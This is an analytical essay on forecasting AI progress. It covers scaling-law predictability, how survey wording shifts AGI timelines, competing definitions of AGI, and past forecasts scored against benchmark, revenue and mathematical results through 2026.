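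The ceiling can be hard to see early on. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway from 20% to its ceiling after 1 unit of computing power. The second has a ceiling of 90% and gets halfway after 1.4 units. After a tenth of a unit, they score 24.5% and 24.7%, a difference no ordinary test could detect. After ten units, they score 65% and 81%.

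Later results are similarly mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most training runs stop long before the curve flattens, so a simpler formula without a ceiling often fits just as well. Both formulas gave very reliable predictions in mathematics for up to twice the computing power used in the fit, but they varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with up to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently one with 72 billion would learn mathematics. So reinforcement learning is partly predictable too, but over a much shorter range than the ten-thousandfold range in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

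### Better training methods

All these formulas assume that the training method stays the same, but researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computing power. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but say that the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold.

Over four years, efficiency would improve 16-fold at the lowest rate, 81-fold at the middle rate and about 1,300-fold at the highest, which is 81 times the lowest figure. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, 81 times as much computing power, split optimally between model size and data, would cut the part of the loss above E by a factor of about 2.2. So even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips a company will have in 2030 could be quite unsure how good its models will be.

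Bengio and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to a lack of data on new designs and on how efficiently models are trained and run. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more of their results. But past results don't show when someone will find a much better method, just as they didn't with AlexNet.

### Would a definition of intelligence help?

Scoring seems to explain many of the sudden jumps, though the 92% figure doesn't mean that it explains 92% of the unpredictability. A definition of intelligence wouldn't settle whether a sum with one wrong digit should get partial credit. People already agree on what addition is, and they can remove the unpredictability that comes from scoring by recording how close each answer was.

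Even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence, random starting parameters, noisy training and undiscovered methods would still be sources of uncertainty. Researchers can repeat training runs to measure how much chance matters, but a company can't use those results to predict how chance will affect its one large run.

More exact definitions of the tasks would help forecasting. If two laboratories use different numbers of answer choices, they aren't running the same test, and a forecast based on one may fail on the other. An agreed definition of intelligence might also lead researchers to focus on forecasting results on the same few tests.

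But tests built from a careful definition could still produce jumps in scores. Chollet built ARC-AGI from such a definition, and it gives credit for a grid only if every square is right. Strict scoring may therefore explain some of the jump from 5% to o3's 75.7% in 2024, although o3 was also a new kind of model.

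## Surveys: how the wording of the target changes a forecast

The sceptics have a much better case against forecasts of when machines will match people than against forecasts of a model's loss, which is a precisely defined number. Forecasters first have to decide what matching people means. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers two questions that seem to describe the same event, and the answers have always been more than fifty years apart.

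### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts e-mailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of those it reached, or 2,778 people, replied (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Randomly chosen groups answered different questions, both to keep the survey short and to test the effect of wording. One group estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, defined the same way but for every occupation instead of every task. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases like jury service, where being human is an advantage.

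Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116.

The gap already appeared in the first survey, where researchers put full automation 122 years away (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

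| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by 69 years, more than five times as much. In December 2024, the difference between the two wordings was still 56 years, while the HLMI date had moved by only five years since the previous survey.

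From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both dates have moved earlier in every survey since then, but the researchers' answers still differ widely on the timing.

### Why the answers differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the other question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Before that question, they had also named a job that would be among the last to be automated, most often a computer or mathematical job, a category that includes their own. The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing their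 staff.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2026, contains that last misreading. It describes the estimate for full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, though the question asked only about feasibility. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and human researchers checked it.

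The way AI Impacts combines answers may also widen the gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and then averaged the curves. Suppose 40% of respondents think some occupation will always need a human. The averaged curve can then reach 50% only at a date by which the other 60% give full automation about an 83% chance, which may be decades after the date by which most of them think it likely.

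None of these explanations involves the meaning of "intelligence". Despite its name, HLMI is defined only in terms of tasks, workers and costs. An agreed definition of intelligence wouldn't help respondents decide whether to consider jobs such as plumbing, though a sceptic could fairly point out that AI Impacts had to invent its targets because the field has no agreed target.

The form of a question can matter even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents by which year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They asked the other half how likely it was to arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost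 a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The effect isn't always so large. The median answers to three differently worded questions about whether AI would cause human extinction or something similar were 5%, 5% and 10%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey and recommended pooling the answers to the two questions and reporting a range. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. Pooling makes sense if the two groups had the same event in mind, but otherwise the pooled dates don't describe either group's event.

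### Weaker and stronger criteria

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, avoids some of this trouble by listing what a machine must do. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer tricky questions about pronouns, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its stronger question requires a harder Turing test, broad expert knowledge, programming skill and the ability to assemble a complicated model car.

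The RAND report says that forecasts on these questions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. The community's forecast for the stronger question had since moved later, to about November 2033, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). Forecast dates tend to be earlier when the target excludes physical work. In a survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. These forecasters may be more optimistic than Metaculus users in general, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the robotics requirement.

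Lists like these make a forecast checkable, but they can end up measuring something other than what people wanted to know. A company has little reason to teach its best model a video game from 1984, so the weaker question could stay open long after machines are able to meet its criteria. A company could also build a machine just to pass, and that machine might be useless for anything else.

### Disagreeing about the target and about the speed

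If one person expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2045, they may mean different things by AGI or disagree about how fast AI is improving. To find out, we can ask both when AI will be able to do any office job to a stated standard. If they answer 2029 and 2031, they mostly disagreed about what AGI means. If they answer 2029 and 2043, they mostly disagree about how fast AI is improving, and agreeing on a definition won't resolve that.

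The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, used METR's benchmark to ask when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and 2037 for the public.

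These groups hardly disagreed about the near future. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. AI would reach eight hours around September 2027 at the pace the experts expected for 2026, and around the end of 2027 at the public's pace. Median answers to separate questions needn't fit together into one forecast, but the experts, and especially the public, seem to have expected progress to slow down, a disagreement that the exact criterion makes easy to see.

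A single person can also give very different dates for different targets. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander then gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years from that point for AI to actually do half of those jobs. A reader who saw the two forecasts quoted separately could easily think they came from two people with opposing views.

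Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Both groups were asked about the same target, so the difference is probably mostly about how fast they expect AI to improve, though people may have different ideas of what deserves a Nobel prize. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. Here the target differs from person to person, because a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse in Ohio are predicting the automation of different jobs.

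A survey can define AGI and still leave respondents to decide what would count as meeting the definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. The poll was small, but the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already existed, so they can't have been disagreeing only about how fast it will arrive. They could also have interpreted "a wide range" differently.

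Another approach is to have a panel judge the outcome afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid-progress scenario. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. The panel can settle the question without defining anything, but the forecast is then about the panel's opinions. The experts could all expect rapid progress to be a minority view and still be wrong about AI.

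RAND concludes that unclear definitions cause some but not all of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Has AGI arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had already described the release as the beginning of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society found that neither of them had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman could have used the definition that has been in OpenAI's charter for years.

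AGI Society then compared GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. For some, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Results on others were uneven. The model had nearly mastered FrontierMath's hardest tier but scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

It also wasn't clear which system the claim was about. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra had only turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society points out that a single system may not be able to do everything that several systems can do between them.

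Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, responded to Huang by pointing to a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI was general. People can count how many of the tasks a machine has done even if they disagree about whether these are the right tasks.

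Suppose two people bet in 2020 on whether AGI would exist by the end of 2026, but didn't write down a test. One could now quote Huang and the other Marcus, and neither would have to pay. This is the clearest case of how lacking an agreed definition harms forecasting. Their dispute isn't evidence of whether progress was slow, since they might agree on every benchmark score.

### Vagueness near the goal

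The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the destination of a road trip. Vagueness about the destination matters little while it is far away and more as we get near it. Someone driving from New York to California doesn't have to choose between Los Angeles and San Francisco on the first day, because the road is the same for both. Near the end, the driver needs to know which city it is to decide where to turn or say when the drive will be over.

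The AI Impacts surveys partly fit this comparison. In 2016 researchers expected full automation to take 2.7 times as long as HLMI, 122 years compared with 45. By December 2024 they expected it to take 4.1 times as long, 74 years compared with 18. The choice of question therefore matters more now, relative to the time remaining. But it already made a difference of 77 years in 2016, when both events seemed distant, so a vague target was a problem even then for anyone who wanted a date.

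Toner makes a similar point by comparing AGI to a cloud. From a distance, the word was useful for indicating a direction, away from systems that could only filter spam or read postcodes. The best systems are now inside the cloud, where they meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others'. Toner lists claims that AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people said it was still at least a decade away.

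Toner expects that AI may meet different definitions at very different times because its abilities are so uneven. It might meet a definition based on exams many years before one based on employment. More exact definitions would make the gap between those dates clearer but wouldn't shrink it.

### Clearer milestones

Toner would replace the term AGI with the specific change that a speaker expects to matter, such as AI taking over all AI research or becoming as adaptable as people. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, also wants clearer milestones. She doubts that we have AGI, but doesn't find that debate very interesting. She proposes asking when there will be a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, with their supporting robots, factories and power stations, could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

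Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast crazy, and she counts this as an advantage. Two people can agree that today's models are AGI without noticing that they expect completely different futures, and asking them about self-sufficient AI would reveal the difference.

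Cotra's milestone is better for revealing disagreement than for scoring forecasts. Nobody can test it by removing the humans, and she expects a period in which people still do odd jobs in an industry full of robots and it isn't clear whether the industry could run without them. To score such a prediction, a forecaster would have to add something observable, such as a chip factory running for a year without human workers.

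### Is there a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone, however carefully somebody defines it. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which Manhattan Project scientists could see at once had worked, and which changed the war within weeks. They don't expect AGI to be recognizable immediately or to have such rapid effects. People care about AGI for the effects they expect it to have, but define it by what a system can do, and the same system might transform an economy or barely affect it, depending on how people use it. So Narayanan and Kapoor think we could identify AGI only in retrospect.

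They also noted, well before Huang and Brockman spoke, that AI companies have strong financial reasons to declare they have built AGI, and argued that such a declaration wouldn't give businesses or governments any reason to act, because new products, training and reorganisation would still take decades. If they are right, forecasters should spend less time on the date of AGI and more on measures such as how many firms use AI for a given job and how much more those firms produce.

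Cotra disagrees about the speed of adoption, at least within the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once AI is capable of it, because AI companies are keen on new technology and are already trying to automate their own research. This disagreement is factual, and both sides could make dated predictions about it. If Cotra is right, AI capabilities would be a useful early warning, and forecasters who tracked only economy-wide adoption would notice the change late.

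In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up AGI as the field's main goal. They say the familiar term creates an illusion of consensus, because people assume they share a goal when they don't. A vague goal also makes claims hard to refute, since almost any result can count as a step towards it. They recommend setting many specific goals and involving more kinds of people in choosing them.

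Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also explain why people may never agree on a better definition. Deciding which abilities count is partly a value judgment. OpenAI's charter, for example, ranks abilities by the economic value of the work they do, and someone who cares more about scientific understanding or looking after people has no reason to accept that ranking. No experiment can settle such a dispute, but the people who disagree could still each name the abilities they care about and forecast those separately.

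That would replace the single date for AGI with a long list of forecasts. A translator deciding whether to retrain would probably find the forecast for translation more useful than any date for AGI. But the list could be misleading if forecasters treated its items as independent, because automating AI research might bring many of the other dates forward at once.

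## Forecasts scored against what happened

If AI is hard to forecast because the target is vague, forecasts of precisely defined targets should have been much more accurate than forecasts of "human-level AI". Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to check this.

### Early predictions

The scientists who proposed the Dartmouth workshop told the Rockefeller Foundation, when asking it for funding, that ten men could make "a significant advance" in two months, according to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Nobody can score that prediction, because people can decide afterwards what was significant. Herbert Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do is easier to score, because a single job they couldn't do by then was enough to refute it.

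Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Only 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. If someone had predicted only partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, so the 95 dates don't all refer to the same event.

The predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity as a hint that experts were guessing in much the same way as non-experts.

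By 2012 the date had passed for only 15 of the 95 predictions, and all 15 had failed. Any prediction due by then had to be wrong, because nobody had built human-level AI, and those that might prove right were not yet due. The targets were vague, but these 15 would have failed under any ordinary definition of human-level AI, so the vagueness doesn't explain the failures.

The predictions in the database also aren't typical of what researchers believed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Simon's prediction is famous partly because it was so bold. The 67 researchers in a 1970s survey were "not especially optimistic", according to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*.

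At least one early forecast had a fairly exact target. Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 a machine would fool 30% of judges in the imitation game. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, about 25 years later than he estimated.

Armstrong and Sotala thought experts would be bad at predicting human-level AI mainly because they get no feedback. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may retire before finding out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, meaning steady work whose results add up, from insight. People can often predict grind, as they did with the number of transistors on a chip. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It was stated exactly and lacked only a proof, yet mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone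 would find one.

### A tournament from 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity and many nearer-term events. By mid-2025, it could score 38 of the questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did better than the public, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

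The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The experts had given these results probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44% respectively, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that experts had thought 9% likely and superforecasters 2%.

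When one event that a forecaster called 9% likely happens, it doesn't prove much, because about one in eleven such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they aren't independent, since a better way of training models would raise all four results at once.

The same people expected too much of climate technology. So they didn't generally underrate new technology, and they also missed well-defined targets outside AI.

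### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, joined the panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress.

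| Target | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
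| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. The panel's LiveCodeBench Pro question covered only the hard problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of these by 2030. Models had nearly reached that level five years early.

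The time-horizon forecasts may have been out of date when people made them. The best measured horizon was still about 1.5 hours when the institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, but METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart less than three weeks later. If that was the model that passed three hours, some forecasters were predicting something that had already happened. Todd himself forecast six hours by the end of the year and thinks this is on track. But his forecast may be impossible to score, because METR's tasks have become too easy for the newest models.

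Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, even though it is as big on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake does support the sceptics a little. The scores were exact, but Todd had no theory for choosing the scale on which to extend them, and a definition of intelligence wouldn't necessarily have helped him choose. He learned which scale to use from the results, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

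Other forecasters came very close on the same benchmark. In a survey about 2025, their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of the year was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They were also nearly right about RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but models reached 72.6%. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

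One group forecast the FrontierMath score to within a point. Later the same year, Todd expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than the group had expected by the end of 2025. How well the score was defined can't explain the difference. The group looked only a year ahead, and it had recently seen o3 raise the record from 2% to 24%, which may have made another big rise easier to imagine.

### Famous open problems

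Proving a mathematical conjecture is a very exact target because a computer can check the proof. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The question's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of its Pro-level computing on each. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of something nobody could forecast. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked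 proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years late. The other proofs make it hard to believe that the first solution was a fluke, even though a median of 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier date. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted anything like these results. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

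These misses are strong evidence that an exact target doesn't make a forecast reliable. The researchers knew what would count as a solution but not how hard it would be for a machine to find one. Todd, for instance, had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Proofs may now become easier to forecast. If a few hours of computing are often enough to settle an open problem, finding proofs has become more like routine work, and people could estimate how many proofs a given budget will produce. That wouldn't help them forecast progress on the problems the models failed to solve.

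### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd predicted that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly correct, and finds the absence of growth and job losses even more puzzling as a result. GDP is an exact measure, but this forecast was easier to get right because it predicted little change.

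AI company leaders mostly expected too much. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unofficial tally of prominent predictions, makes them look worse. By September it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed:

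- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025

The tally includes Hinton, who is a scientist rather than a company leader, and it covers the most prominent predictions, so we can't use it to estimate how often leaders are right. But it does show that vague predictions are hard to score. Altman could say that programmers were already working with agents in 2025, and Musk could point to a test on which AI beat everyone. Even Amodei's percentage depends on whose code we count.

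A longer record comes from the State of AI Report, which ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These grades are self-assigned, and we can't say whether 48% correct is a good result without knowing how bold each prediction was. But the record does show that predictions about AI can come due and often turn out wrong, so not all of them are meaningless.

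AI 2027 is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project published it in 2025 and has since compared it with events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 20 months after its start would happen after 22 to 29 months.

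That is remarkably close for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, and its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario's writers also estimated the pace of progress, but their answer depends on what they compare. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. The tasks AI completes there are far shorter than those in the scenario. Between June and October 2026, the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied. A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about well-defined, automatically scored tasks and badly wrong about ordinary research.

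### How much the misses prove

The sceptics are right that AI has been hard to predict, but these results don't support their view that the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence is the reason. Forecasters were wrong by a wide margin about percentages, dollar amounts and proofs. They didn't need to know what intelligence is to predict any of these, so a better definition couldn't have fixed their forecasts.

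People call progress slow when it falls short of what they expected, but on most of these targets AI did better than superforecasters, researchers and the public expected. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and that researchers did somewhat better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than experts to every one of the AI results above.

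Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he has been arguing that AGI could come soon, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own large misses, and anyone can check most of his figures. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions years before it knew the answers, and it independently reached the same conclusion about AI.

A bigger worry is that people write forecasting questions about things they can score, such as mathematics and code, and companies can train models on those. None of the targets in the table is about robots, or about how well AI handles a difficult customer. The surprise did extend beyond benchmarks to revenue and use at work, though for use at work it was only 1.7 points. We can learn very little from the forecasts about how fast AI is improving at work that nobody has scored.

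Eighteen months is also a short period, and the targets moved together. If reasoning models were better than people expected, that alone could explain the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon, and some of the miss on revenue. Counting these as four separate failures would overstate the evidence. Simon and Turing overestimated AI progress, so forecasters don't always underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions due in 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over five to eight.

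If the errors keep going in the same direction, forecasters can correct for them, but they may correct too much or at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project has shown this by revising its dates several times within a year.

### A forecast for 2027

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its AI 2027 model, in large part because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

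The project then changed direction. It defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had put his median date for this in late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August his median was November 2027. It had moved about two years earlier in eight months, under the same definition.

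His colleague Eli Lifland's August forecast for the same milestone had a median of January 2030, with a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. This range is so wide that hardly any outcome in the next forty years would count strongly against the forecast, though it may honestly reflect what Lifland knew.

Then METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up in 2026, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were as low as 1.3, so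 progress may not have sped up by as much as 1.7 times.

In the update, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

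The forecasters' methods give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Simpler ways of extending the trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of these methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, and the forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

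In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complains that people waited for METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, some of the surprise in November came from forecasters ignoring evidence they already had.

The Indian Express reports that in November 2026, human researchers at Anthropic were still directing the work and using AI mainly as an assistant. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Someone who used such estimates to score the forecast might therefore declare success much too early.

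The definition isn't an easy alternative, because it concerns a choice that no company is likely to face. If a firm uses AI for nearly all its research but keeps a few people on, outsiders won't know whether it would rather have the best human team without AI. To score the forecast in January 2028, people will have to agree on something they can observe, such as a leading company improving its models for six months without any human researchers. If companies deliberately slow down before then, the forecast's condition won't have been met, and a year without a Superhuman AI Researcher won't count against the forecast.
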